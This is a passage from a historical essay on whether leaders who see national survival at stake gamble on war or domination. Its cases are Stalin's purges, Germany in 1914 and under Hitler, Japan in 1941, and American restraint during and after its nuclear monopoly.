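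Collectivisation forced peasants to give up their land and animals, and the famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people. Germany invaded in June 1941, ten years and four months after the speech. Stalin was right that the danger was serious and that the country would need heavy industry, but an accurate forecast doesn't justify every measure taken in its name. Three of the Red Army's five marshals and many other experienced officers died in the purges of the late 1930s, and it is hard to see how this helped the country survive the war he had predicted.

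### Mass killing and ideas of security

Pinker and Singer both see the main danger in visions of a wonderful future. Jonathan Leader Maynard, a political theorist, disagrees in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022). He argues that the people who organise mass killings mostly justify them with ideas that governments use in ordinary wars and policing. The organisers claim that the victims are dangerous or guilty and that no other course would work. But they take these ideas further, treating whole categories of unarmed people as a military threat. Maynard calls this radicalised security politics.

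He examines Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, the Guatemalan army's killing of Maya villagers during the country's civil war, and the Rwandan genocide. The utopian explanation does not easily explain the bombing or the Guatemalan killings. Churchill and Roosevelt were not trying to build a perfect society, and neither were the Guatemalan generals, who wanted to deprive guerrillas of support. Mass killing evidently does not require utopian hopes.

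The timing of Stalin's purges also fits Maynard's view. The Soviet secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, when Germany and Japan were arming and Soviet leaders expected war. Many victims belonged to groups the regime thought might help an invader, such as ethnic Poles and Germans, or peasants who had lost their farms in collectivisation. If the main purpose had been to build socialism, the killing would probably have peaked earlier, when the regime was transforming the countryside.

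But the utopian explanation still accounts for part of this. Those peasants had grievances because the regime had ruined them in the name of socialism, and Marxist ideas about class helped make a fairly prosperous farmer look like an enemy. Maynard gives ideology an important role because it shapes whom leaders see as a threat, so both explanations can be true of the same regime. He also does not claim that fear for security is enough by itself, and most governments that face serious threats do not kill civilians in large numbers.

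His evidence concerns mass killing rather than total control. A government can ban every newspaper and rival party without killing many people, and may do so for different reasons. Still, Stalin and Yoon both spoke of hostile foreigners and their accomplices at home, and the followers in De Figueiredo and Weingast's account support repression because they are afraid.

If Maynard is right, Singer's warning needs some adjustment, because the prospect of settling the galaxy may be less dangerous than the belief that particular people are about to prevent it. An artificial plague, unlike an asteroid, would be the work of people a government could arrest. A government that feared such a plague might start by monitoring biologists, then extend the monitoring to anyone who objected to it.

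## Regimes that gambled: Germany and Japan

Germany went to war in 1914 and 1939, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941. All three gambles ended in defeat, and in both countries influential men had said beforehand that the nation faced greatness or ruin. To judge whether that belief influenced the leaders who chose war, we need to know what they said was at stake and whether they also said it in private, where they had less reason to exaggerate. We also need to know how likely they thought they were to win, and what they had wanted before the danger appeared. Since all three cases ended in war, we can't tell from them how often the belief leads to war.

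### Germany in 1914

Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired cavalry general, titled a chapter "Weltmacht oder Niedergang". English translators render the last word as either "downfall" or "decline", and "decline" is closer. A country in decline loses rank, but it still exists and may recover.

Bernhardi wrote just after the Morocco crisis of 1911, in which Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir and then settled for a piece of Central Africa. The introduction to a translated selection from his *Germany and the Next War* (1912) describes the book as an implicit attack on the government for its lack of determination. His ideas matched those of the Pan-German League, a nationalist pressure group, but differed from the official views of the Kaiser's government and even of the general staff. Much of what he wrote was a complaint about status. In *The Inevitability of War* (1912), he laments that Germany's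 political position falls far short of its people's cultural worth. His slogan is therefore poor evidence of why the government went to war.

In July 1914, Germany's leaders had a more specific fear, that Russia's growing army and railways would make their war plan unworkable. Russia had about two and a half times Germany's population, and its industry was growing quickly. That summer Russia adopted a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, while French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border sooner. Germany's plan depended on beating France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its full strength to bear, so the new railways would wreck it even if Russia never meant to attack.

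German leaders talked about this in private. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable, and the sooner the better. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled that Moltke had urged a preventive war on him in the spring of 1914, because Russia would finish arming in two or three years. The diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, has the chancellor saying in early July that the future belonged to Russia, which grew and grew and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. Historians dispute whether Riezler later rewrote that month's entries.

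Dale Copeland puts this fear at the centre of his explanation in *The Origins of Major War*. He argues that a state is most likely to start a major war when it still has the strongest army but expects a deep decline that it cannot stop by other means. In his account, Bethmann Hollweg wanted a great war in July 1914 and managed the crisis so that Russia would mobilise first and take the blame. Blaming Russia would win German socialists' support for the war and might keep Britain out.

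The obvious difficulty for Copeland is that Bethmann Hollweg sent telegrams on the night of 29 July pressing Austria to accept mediation. Copeland treats them as part of the effort to make Russia look responsible for the war. Many historians take them closer to face value. Konrad Jarausch describes the chancellor's policy as a calculated risk, in which he hoped that Austria would crush Serbia while Russia stood aside, but accepted a general war if Russia intervened. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), denies that any one government planned the war and holds several responsible. Fritz Fischer, whose work began the modern dispute in the 1960s, put more weight on Germany's wish to become a world power than on its fear of Russia.

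Germany's conduct in 1905 is some evidence against Fischer. Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in revolution, so Germany could have fought France with little danger from the east. Germany and France were already quarreling over Morocco, but Germany didn't go to war. Nine years later, it risked war against much stronger enemies. Growing fear explains this change better than a constant appetite for conquest does, although Germany had a different chancellor and chief of staff in 1905, and they may simply have been more cautious.

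In 1914 Germany's leaders thought they might well win a war, but they were far from sure. Moltke believed Germany could win one then but doubted it would still be able to by 1917. Years earlier, he had warned the Kaiser that a war with France would be long and exhausting. According to Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg called his policy a leap in the dark.

It is harder to establish what Germany's leaders had wanted before the war. The clearest list of conquests is a programme that Bethmann Hollweg's office drew up in September 1914, about five weeks after the war began. It would have crippled France, made Belgium a dependent state, pushed Russia back from the German border and placed much of Europe in a customs union under German leadership. Its stated general aim was lasting security in west and east. Fischer thought it reflected ambitions that went back well before the war. But men who had wanted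 only to escape a Russian threat might have written the same list once victory looked close, in which case the wish for conquest arose during the war and did not cause it.

Germany in 1914 is a fairly good example of fear pushing a government towards a war it had earlier chosen not to fight, but a weaker example of an all-or-nothing belief. Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg feared that Germany would become too weak to stand up to Russia, which is closer to Bernhardi's "decline" than to permanent subjection.

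### Hitler's deadline

Hitler's formula was harsher than Bernhardi's. He wrote in the second volume of *Mein Kampf* (1926) that Germany "will either be a world power or there will be no Germany". Germany then had an army of 100,000 men and no air force, so he could not have meant that it was about to lose a military lead. He did not give his commanders a date for war until 1937.

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his foreign minister and the heads of the armed forces in Berlin. He said the subject was too important for the full cabinet, and asked the men to treat his words as his testament if he died. His military adjutant wrote up the meeting five days later in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937). According to this summary, Hitler began by arguing that Germany had more than 85 million people on too little land, and that staying that way was the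 greatest danger to the German race. He then rejected the peaceful alternatives. He said Germany could not feed itself because its soil was already close to exhaustion, and could not rely on trade because Britain controlled the sea routes. He concluded that Germany had to take farmland in Europe by force.

Fear could explain the reasoning so far, but Hitler also said that the Germans' numbers gave them a right to more living space than other peoples, and asked where Germany could gain the most with the least sacrifice. He reckoned that Austria and Czechoslovakia would yield food for five or six million people, assuming Germany could drive out three million of their inhabitants.

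Hitler set 1943 to 1945 as the latest date for war. By then, he expected, other countries would have rearmed, German weapons would be growing obsolete, and the Nazi movement and its leaders would be getting old. He said the only certainty about those years was that Germany could wait no longer. He would strike earlier if civil strife tied down the French army or if France went to war with another country, which he thought might happen as soon as 1938. Either situation would have made it easy to act, and a leader who was going to war only because time was running out would have had less interest in them.

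Hitler admitted that force always involved risk, but he was convinced that Britain would stay out and that France would not fight without Britain. War Minister Blomberg and General Fritsch, the head of the army, objected that France could fight Italy and still put a superior army on Germany's western border. Blomberg added that the Czech fortifications would seriously hamper a German attack. Foreign Minister Neurath doubted that a war between France and Italy was near. Their recorded objections were all about risk, and by February 1938 Hitler had removed all three from their posts.

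Although the meeting was secret, Hitler had reason to impress on the service chiefs that the matter was urgent. According to Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, the chiefs had asked for the meeting because they did not have enough steel and their rearmament was falling behind its targets. Hitler's later actions also departed from the scenarios he had given them. He took Austria in March 1938 and the Czech borderlands that autumn, although France was neither in civil war nor at war with Italy.

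In August 1939, ten days before the invasion of Poland, Hitler told his commanders that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years and that an assassin might kill him at any time. Both were reasons to fight soon. A few days later Göring reportedly urged him to stop playing *va banque*, a card-game term for a bet equal to everything in the bank. Hitler replied that he had played *va banque* all his life. Taken literally, his reply counts against the idea that a desperate situation made him a gambler, and it supports Fearon's suspicion that he liked risk for its own sake. But he sometimes responded to the odds. He put off the attack, though only by six days, when Britain signed an alliance with Poland on 25 August and Mussolini declined to join the war.

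The economic historian Adam Tooze gives the best account of why the war began when it did. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), he argues that German rearmament was reaching its limits by 1939 because the country was short of foreign currency, steel and other materials. Britain and France were arming fast and could buy from the United States. Hitler had nothing to gain by waiting, because Germany's lead was at or near its peak and its pact with the Soviet Union in August gave it supplies that a British blockade could not cut off. Tooze also gives a large role to Hitler's belief that a Jewish conspiracy, with Roosevelt's government as its instrument, was organising the world against Germany.

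Others put less weight on the deadline. Richard Overy has argued that the German economy was not in crisis in 1939, and that Hitler expected the war with Poland to stay local. On that view, Hitler ended up at war with Britain more because he misjudged how it would respond than because he was gambling on defeating it.

Whichever account is right about 1939, Hitler had chosen his aim long before. On 3 February 1933, four days after he became chancellor, he told his generals that Germany might use its future power to conquer living space in the east and Germanise it. Germany had no military advantage to lose then. Its neighbours were far stronger, and he feared that France might attack before he had rearmed. Britain and France later rearmed largely because he did, so his own plans largely created the deadline. If he had not wanted land in the east, the British and French arms programmes would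 have threatened very little that Germany needed.

A defender of the motive claim could answer that Hitler's all-or-nothing belief is as old as his ambition, since both appear in *Mein Kampf*. He thought that races either expand or die, and to someone who believes this, conquest is a kind of self-defence. This may well be true of him, but he never had power at a time when he lacked the belief, so we can't tell from his case whether the belief produced the ambition or gave him a way to describe it.

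The invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 is also a poor example of a leader accepting bad odds, because Hitler and most of his generals expected the Red Army to collapse within a few months. They were badly wrong, and overconfidence is enough to explain their mistake. Hitler did think Germany had limited time to act. In Tooze's account, he wanted Soviet grain and oil so that Germany could survive a long war against Britain and, eventually, the United States.

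### Japan's choice in 1941

Most Japanese leaders knew that they would probably lose a long war, but they went to war anyway. Between April and December 1941, the leading ministers and the heads of the army and navy held 56 "Liaison Conferences" relevant to that decision (Record, 2009, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*). They took their main decisions to an Imperial Conference, where the emperor almost always sat in silence. Many of the minutes of these meetings survive and appeared in English as *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

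In July 1941 Japan occupied the south of French Indochina, from where it could attack Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets. Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and to tighten the restrictions now and then. But officials in the State and Treasury departments, who thought Japan would give way under pressure, refused every licence and payment, and he did not overrule them when he found out. Japan lost about four-fifths of its oil supply and between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. Its oil reserves would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less if it fought.

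The Americans wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina before they would restore trade. Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, told an Imperial Conference on 6 September that Japan's fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. The war and navy ministries warned in a paper at the same conference that every concession would lead to another demand, until the empire lay "prostrate at the feet of the United States". Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, so it should fight.

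Other statements were less extreme. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, feared that Japan would be a "third-class nation" in two or three years if it did nothing. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the emperor, said that giving in would throw away what Japan had gained from its wars with China and Russia and its seizure of Manchuria, and then that the country's existence was in danger. The speakers moved between losing rank, losing an empire and ceasing to exist without remarking on the difference. This is probably the clearest example in the three cases of leaders framing a very large loss as a total one.

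Japan's leaders thought their odds were poor. The United States had ten times Japan's industrial strength. Japan's navy had 70 percent of the American tonnage in late 1941, and its planners correctly expected that to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, not counting any losses. The September paper described an American surrender as nearly impossible. The planners hoped to seize the resources of Southeast Asia, fortify the islands of the Pacific and inflict such heavy losses on any attempt to retake them that the American public would tire of the war, perhaps after Germany had defeated Britain. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told an earlier prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

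Some of their hope rested on contempt for Americans, whom many officers thought too comfortable and divided to bear a long war. These officers also thought that Japanese spirit would make up for a shortage of steel. Also, nobody had the job of saying that the war was hopeless. The army had no plan for fighting the United States and had not studied its strength. It considered that war the navy's business and saw no need to worry as long as the navy did not flatly say that it would lose. Nagano and his colleagues, who knew the Americans better, never quite said so. In *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's book *Japan 1941*, Kingston relays her point that this way of deciding left nobody feeling responsible for the war. The motive claim is about a leader who weighs his chances, and Japan in 1941 did not really have such a leader.

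Not everyone thought the choice was between war and ruin. On 12 October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, called a meeting with four of his ministers. According to a document described by JACAR, an online archive of Japanese government records, the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, still saw room for an agreement with the United States. Konoe resigned a few days later, and Tojo, who had refused to withdraw from China, replaced him.

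The American note of 26 November repeated the demand that Japan leave China. According to a recollection of the next day's Liaison Conference, printed as *Appendix No 3*, the participants were "dumbfounded" and took the note as an ultimatum that its writers knew was unacceptable. But on 5 November they had already set a deadline for war, and on the 10th ships for the attack on Pearl Harbor had begun to leave port. The note can at most have silenced the remaining doubters.

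### An empire that came before the embargo

The embargo cannot have made Japan want an empire, because Japan had already annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, an Imperial Conference approved the move into southern Indochina and resolved to go ahead even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. By then the United States had been cutting off scrap iron, steel and aviation fuel for a year, and Japanese leaders reasonably feared that oil would be next. Even so, the embargo was a response to Japan's decision to move into southern Indochina.

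Fear may still have driven the earlier conquests. *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi, 2025), a study in Japanese, traces them through the army's own papers. The First World War had persuaded Japanese officers that a country without its own raw materials would lose the next long war. In 1917 Major Kuniaki Koiso argued that Japan should get them from Manchuria, and in 1923 the general staff concluded that if Japan lost control of the sea it would have to supply itself from China. Kanji Ishiwara, one of the officers who arranged the seizure of Manchuria, also hoped that it would hold back the Soviet Union. He expressed both fear and greed, judging Manchuria's resources too small to make Japan the champion of the East but enough to relieve the present emergency and prepare for a great leap.

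Manchuria's main product was soybeans, and it yielded less iron ore, coal and oil than the army's planners had hoped. In Kobayashi's account, the army responded to each disappointment by going further, first into north China and then into full-scale war. The army grew from 17 divisions before that war to 49 by the end of 1940, and military spending rose from about 1.2 billion yen in 1936 to 7.1 billion. The war used up so much imported material that it increased the dependence on the United States that the army had set out to end. In 1938 the general staff planned to start withdrawing troops if the war had not ended by 1940, but it dropped the plan when commanders in China resisted.

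Each conquest Japan made in the name of safety gave it something new to protect, as with Balfour's gateways of India. Kobayashi rejects the view, which he says is common in the United States, that Japan followed a master plan to rule Asia. If he is right, Japan's ambitions when it went to war in 1941 had grown out of its earlier attempts to feel secure, mixed with resentment at a world order that seemed to deny it equal rank.

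### Why Japan accepted such odds

Scott Sagan disagrees with the many historians who have called the decision irrational. In a passage that Record quotes, he describes the leaders as holding "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". In his account, they had consistent aims, considered their options and chose the one that seemed least bad.

The frightened leader in the earlier example reasons this way. He thinks defeat is as bad as ruin, so he cares almost only about whether an attack improves his chance of winning. If waiting offers no chance, a war he thinks he has a one-in-fifty chance of winning is worth fighting. Once Nagano's colleagues accepted his claim that Japan would be ruined either way, poor odds were no longer an argument against war.

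Sagan does not examine the leaders' crucial belief that submission would be as bad as defeat. Leaving China would have been humiliating, and the Americans might have asked for more. But in the war about three million Japanese died, most of the country's large cities burned, and Japan lost every colony it had. Afterwards, without an empire and relying on American protection and foreign oil, Japan became far richer than it had ever been. Nobody in 1941 could have known that, and the Americans might have been less generous to a defiant Japan than they were to the defeated country they occupied. Still, Japan's leaders hardly discussed whether submission would really be as bad as defeat.

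Some scholars try to explain why submission looked so terrible by using prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks to avoid losses. Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte argued in 1997 that members of the Liaison Conferences measured every option against the empire they hoped to build in Asia, so any compromise felt like a loss. Kobayashi objects that Levi and Whyte treated men from rival institutions as a single decision-maker and looked only at the last five months, when pressure to agree within a small group might explain the result just as well. He studies the army instead, because he thinks its refusal to leave China was decisive. On 5 November Tojo told the Imperial Conference that Japan had sent a million men to China, that more than a hundred thousand had died, that the country had borne four years of hardship and spent tens of billions of yen, and that all this had to bear fruit.

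That argument rests on losses already suffered, as in the case of the Dutch contestant who kept refusing the banker's offers after losing his best prizes. But a general tendency to gamble when losing explains only part of such a decision. Suppose a leader thinks he has a 10 percent chance of keeping everything by fighting, and will otherwise lose everything. If he cares only about the average result, he fights when conceding would lose him more than 90 percent of what he has. Using the standard estimate of how people's sensitivity to losses declines as losses grow, the threshold is 89 percent. It falls to about 75 percent if he also gives small chances as much extra weight as people typically do in experiments. In each case he has to believe that he would lose most of what he values by conceding. Kobayashi recognises this and also criticises Levi and Whyte for not showing how enormous the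 loss seemed to the people deciding.

Kobayashi's own answer is also open to doubt. As he acknowledges, prospect theory doesn't explain how people come to see their situation, so the historian has to infer it. A historian who already knows that Japan chose war can always find a point of comparison that makes withdrawal look unbearable. Kobayashi calls the choice inevitable from the army's point of view, which seems too strong given that the general staff had considered withdrawing only three years earlier. He also notes that gains and losses are easier to identify for Japan in 1941 than for Germany before the First World War, so the theory may be less useful for Germany.

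### What the belief changed

In Hitler's Germany and in Japan, the wish for conquest came well before the crisis in which leaders said that everything was at stake. Hitler would have wanted territory in the east even if nothing had threatened him. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Japan did not yet face an oil embargo, but Hara called the invasion "the chance of a lifetime for Japan" and urged an attack on Siberia while the Russians were busy. He wanted to attack a neighbour because it had become weak. Only Germany in 1914 offers much evidence that fear of the future gave a government a new reason for war, and historians still disagree about that case.

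The evidence on timing is much stronger. Moltke counted the years until Russia was ready, Hitler named the years in which Germany's lead would end, and Suzuki counted months of fuel. Each thought that war now was better than war later, and Tooze and Record show that the calculation about relative strength in 1939 and 1941 was broadly correct. It was correct partly because of the regimes' own actions. Leaders who arm or expand because they think time is short may leave themselves even less of it. Germany enlarged its army in 1913, and France and Russia enlarged theirs over the next year and a half. Japan's advance into Indochina brought on the embargo.

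The three cases differ most in whether leaders knowingly accepted bad odds. Hitler usually thought the odds were good, and Germany's leaders in 1914 thought they were fair. Only Japan's leaders went to war expecting that they would probably lose a long one, and they did so after persuading themselves that peace would also ruin them.

Leaders can also accept terrible odds without seeking conquest. Record compares Japan with Britain after Dunkirk, when Churchill fought on without an ally on the continent or any way to challenge Hitler's control of it. This gamble was about as desperate as Japan's, but Churchill took it to keep his country independent. In Record's view, Britain could survive only if the United States and the Soviet Union entered the war, which depended on Germany and Japan making enormous mistakes. Lord Halifax and others in the cabinet wanted to find out what terms Hitler might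 offer, but Churchill refused because he thought a settlement would leave Britain at Hitler's mercy.

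## Leaders who saw everything at stake and held back

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union in those four years or order it to submit, although several well-known people wanted it to do one or the other. This is the usual counterexample to the claim that leaders with everything at stake will fight for supremacy. How much it proves depends on how much the American advantage was worth, and Panickssery doubted that it was worth much.

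### What the monopoly could have won

In September 1945, American air planners estimated that they would need at least 123 bombs, and preferably 466, to destroy the most important Soviet cities. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought these numbers were too high. The United States had two bombs at the end of that year. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the war plans of the next few years, and the table lists them with the size of the arsenal.

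| Year | American bombs | What planners expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | Bombers based in Britain, Egypt and India would wreck Soviet war industry, with an invasion to follow if necessary |
| 1947 | 13 | Much the same bombing, with smaller forces |
| 1948 | 50 | Bombing of industry, while allied troops retreated and tried to hold the Rhine |
| 1949 | 170 | Attacks on 70 cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the will to fight |

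In 1948, America's atomic bombs were stored unassembled. It took 39 men more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers, all at a single base in New Mexico, could carry them.

*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), written in May 1949 by a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, estimated that if the attack on 70 Soviet cities went entirely to plan, it would kill up to 2.7 million people but not bring about a surrender. The committee thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, and that the bombing would convince most Soviet people that their government had been right about foreign powers. It still wanted to use the bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the plan that the Joint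 Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, approved that December. The chiefs expected to lose Western Europe, hold on to Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944.

American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that only about a third of them were at full strength, and the Soviet armed forces had shrunk from over 11 million people to fewer than 3 million by 1948. The American army had shrunk too, to about 550,000. But Truman had to rely on his advisers, who expected a war to be long and to begin with the loss of the allies he wanted to protect.

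But the arsenal was small partly by choice. In July 1945 Groves expected seven bombs in December alone, with output rising after that. Even at a steady seven a month, the United States would have passed the planners' minimum of 123 in the spring of 1947. Instead, many of the scientists went home and production slumped, and Truman did not learn how few bombs he had until April 1947. Faults in the plutonium reactors caused some of the shortfall, but a government that meant to exploit its monopoly would have treated those faults as an emergency.

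### Calls for an ultimatum or a war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison in 1918 for his campaign against the First World War. In September 1945 he wrote to a friend that the world could be saved only if the United States made war on Russia within two years and established a world empire, but that he would not dream of advocating this. Over the next three years he advocated something close to it, arguing in articles and lectures that the United States should use its monopoly on atomic weapons to set up a world government, and should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join.

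Russell expected the Russians to give way, and scholars still disagree about whether he wanted a war or only a believable threat. But in a letter of May 1948 he wrote that if the Russians fought, they might overrun Western Europe and send most of its educated people to labour camps, and that war would be worthwhile even then. He told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that he did not repent of his earlier view, and that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

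Russell had no taste for empire, but he came to want a kind of empire because he thought the alternatives were submission or a later war in which both sides had atomic bombs. He is a clear example of an all-or-nothing belief changing what someone wanted. But he commanded no army, so he would not have had to order an attack himself. By 1958, when both sides had hydrogen bombs, he was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

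Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that it was time to order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities if they refused. He was more cautious after he became prime minister again. In March 1954, after reading about an American hydrogen bomb test, he wrote to Eisenhower that four or five such bombs would kill several million people in London.

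Some American officers had similar ideas. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs marked these paragraphs for the president's attention and did not try to discredit them. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off was a form of defence. In 1950 he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. The head of the air force removed him from his post. Days earlier, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, had said that the United States should be willing to start a war to force other countries to cooperate for peace.

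Gentile thinks the idea of preventive war was widespread among planners, whereas Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist of the time, remembered its supporters as a very small but earnest minority. Truman opposed it. He said in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace. In 1948 he had told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women and children. But he had ordered its use in 1945, so he objected more to starting a war than to bombing cities during one.

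According to Holloway, Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. He came closest in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when he sent bombers to Europe that were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An ultimatum of the kind Russell wanted might well have failed, because Stalin feared that any concession would invite further pressure, and the bomb made him more stubborn.

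The United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union before 1949, which is enough to explain why it did not attack. Its failure to build more bombs suggests that its leaders also had little wish to attack. But the American nuclear monopoly is a weak counterexample, because Truman did not think that time was running out. The CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and some officials expected one much later. The monopoly is even weaker evidence of what a state would do with a decisive strategic advantage, since the United States never had one.

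### Civilisation at stake in 1950

The years after the Soviet Union first tested a bomb are a harder test of American restraint, because the American lead was large and clearly temporary. By the official count, the United States had 299 bombs in 1950 (Holloway uses an estimate of 369) and more than 1,000 in 1953. The Soviet Union had a handful in 1950 and perhaps 120 in 1953.

In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American policy. Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting of the resulting top secret paper, the National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950). *NSC-68* said that the contest with the Soviet Union could bring the destruction "not only of this Republic but of civilization itself". It also said that the Kremlin was seeking to dominate the world and would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years.

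Some of this was salesmanship. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the purpose of the paper was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, according to Air Force Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. The paper was meant to win a large increase in military spending from a president who was trying to cut it. But exaggerating the stakes would have made it harder to argue against war, and the paper still argued against it.

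The drafters argued first that an atomic attack would not force the Kremlin to surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most or all of Europe and Asia, destroying the free institutions that the war was supposed to save. They added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would be morally corrosive. Even a victory would do little to win the contest of ideas, because people elsewhere would doubt that the war had been just, and it would then be hard to build a decent international order. The drafters made one exception, for a Soviet attack that was already on its way or about to begin. American planners kept that exception in a later draft paper, *Some Elements of a National Military Strategy*, which allowed for launching a war only when they were convinced that an all-out Soviet attack was imminent.

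The drafters gave all these reasons together, so we can't tell whether the moral ones would have been enough if the odds had been good. They also wanted to win the contest by other means, and proposed a rapid build-up of every kind of force. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority.

The record on control at home is mixed. Nitze and his colleagues warned that a free society might go too far in suppressing its opponents when milder measures would work better. Truman had already begun screening federal employees for loyalty in 1947, and several thousand resigned or lost their jobs. In September 1950 Congress passed a bill that required communist organisations to register and allowed the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency. Truman vetoed it, saying that a free country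 punishes people for their crimes and never for their opinions, but Congress overrode him. The United States harassed communists and many non-communists, but its opposition party survived and won the next presidential election.

### Eisenhower's question

In a memorandum dated 8 September 1953, Eisenhower told Dulles, his secretary of state, that he feared an endless arms contest would end in war or dictatorship. The Soviet Union had tested a type of hydrogen bomb four weeks earlier. *United States National Security Policy*, part of the State Department's official record, places the memorandum directly after one in which Dulles suggested a dramatic effort to relax tensions, perhaps with Soviet and American troops both withdrawing from parts of Europe.

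Eisenhower agreed that the effort was worth making. His question about whether duty to future generations might require war applied only if the effort failed, and he did not answer it in the memorandum. He thought that men who understood these weapons and still refused to put them under international control were probably planning to use them.

Eisenhower returned to it two weeks later. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for 24 September record him saying that the hour of decision seemed to be at hand and that they might soon have to consider throwing everything at the enemy at once. A cautious president was reasoning in private very much as the motive claim predicts.

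But in July Eisenhower had told his advisers that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, because there would be no individual freedom afterwards. If both the contest and the war led to dictatorship, war was no escape, so he needed a way to make the contest affordable. The policy that the National Security Council (1953) adopted in October aimed to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the economy or undermining American institutions. Eisenhower would rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which was much cheaper than matching Soviet armies. Claremont Review of Books' *A New Look at the New Look* also connects the policy with his fear that military spending would lead to inflation and economic controls, and so turn America into a garrison state. His officials no longer expected a particular year of greatest danger, and planned instead for a long rivalry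 in which economic strength would matter most.

Others kept proposing war. In the spring of 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs asked whether the United States should deliberately bring on a war before the Soviet arsenal grew too large. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's head, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. In June Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers to imagine that they had destroyed every major Soviet city in a day. He asked what they would do with the victory, which would leave people starving from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government or communications. In August he told reporters that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war. By January 1955 his government had formally rejected it.

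### Accepting a risk over Cuba

When American officials discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, few thought that national survival depended on removing the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said on the first day that the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all. By Holloway's figures, the United States had 203 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 36, and about eight times as many nuclear weapons overall. Yet John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and prepared an invasion, and he later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. The American government took that risk to protect its credibility and the president's standing, which suggests that leaders can risk catastrophe without believing that everything is at stake.

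Both leaders then drew back. Nikita Khrushchev told his colleagues that he had never meant to start a war, and wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on two ends of a rope and tightening a knot that neither would be able to untie. He removed the missiles, and in return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Fear of ruin could restrain both men because both could survive a compromise.

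An American invasion would have ended Fidel Castro's government and probably his life. On 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union should launch a nuclear attack on them first and remove the danger for good. Khrushchev was appalled. The leader with the most to lose was the one who recommended nuclear war, though this is only one letter, written by an unusually bold man at a very tense moment.

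Moral arguments had some influence too. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, opposed a surprise air strike on Cuba and compared it to Pearl Harbor. The Soviet missiles were not yet ready to fire, and the United States had overwhelming military superiority around the island, so his objection did not depend on American military weakness in the area. The president had other reasons to refuse, including the risk that Khrushchev would respond by seizing Berlin and the air force's warning that it might not destroy every missile.

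### Letting China have the bomb

In August 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a nuclear-armed China could create a more dangerous situation than any since the Second World War. The month before, Averell Harriman had gone to Moscow with instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Joint Chiefs had listed the military options, which included bombing and even a nuclear strike. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so an attack on it was much less likely to end in ruin than a war with the Soviet Union.

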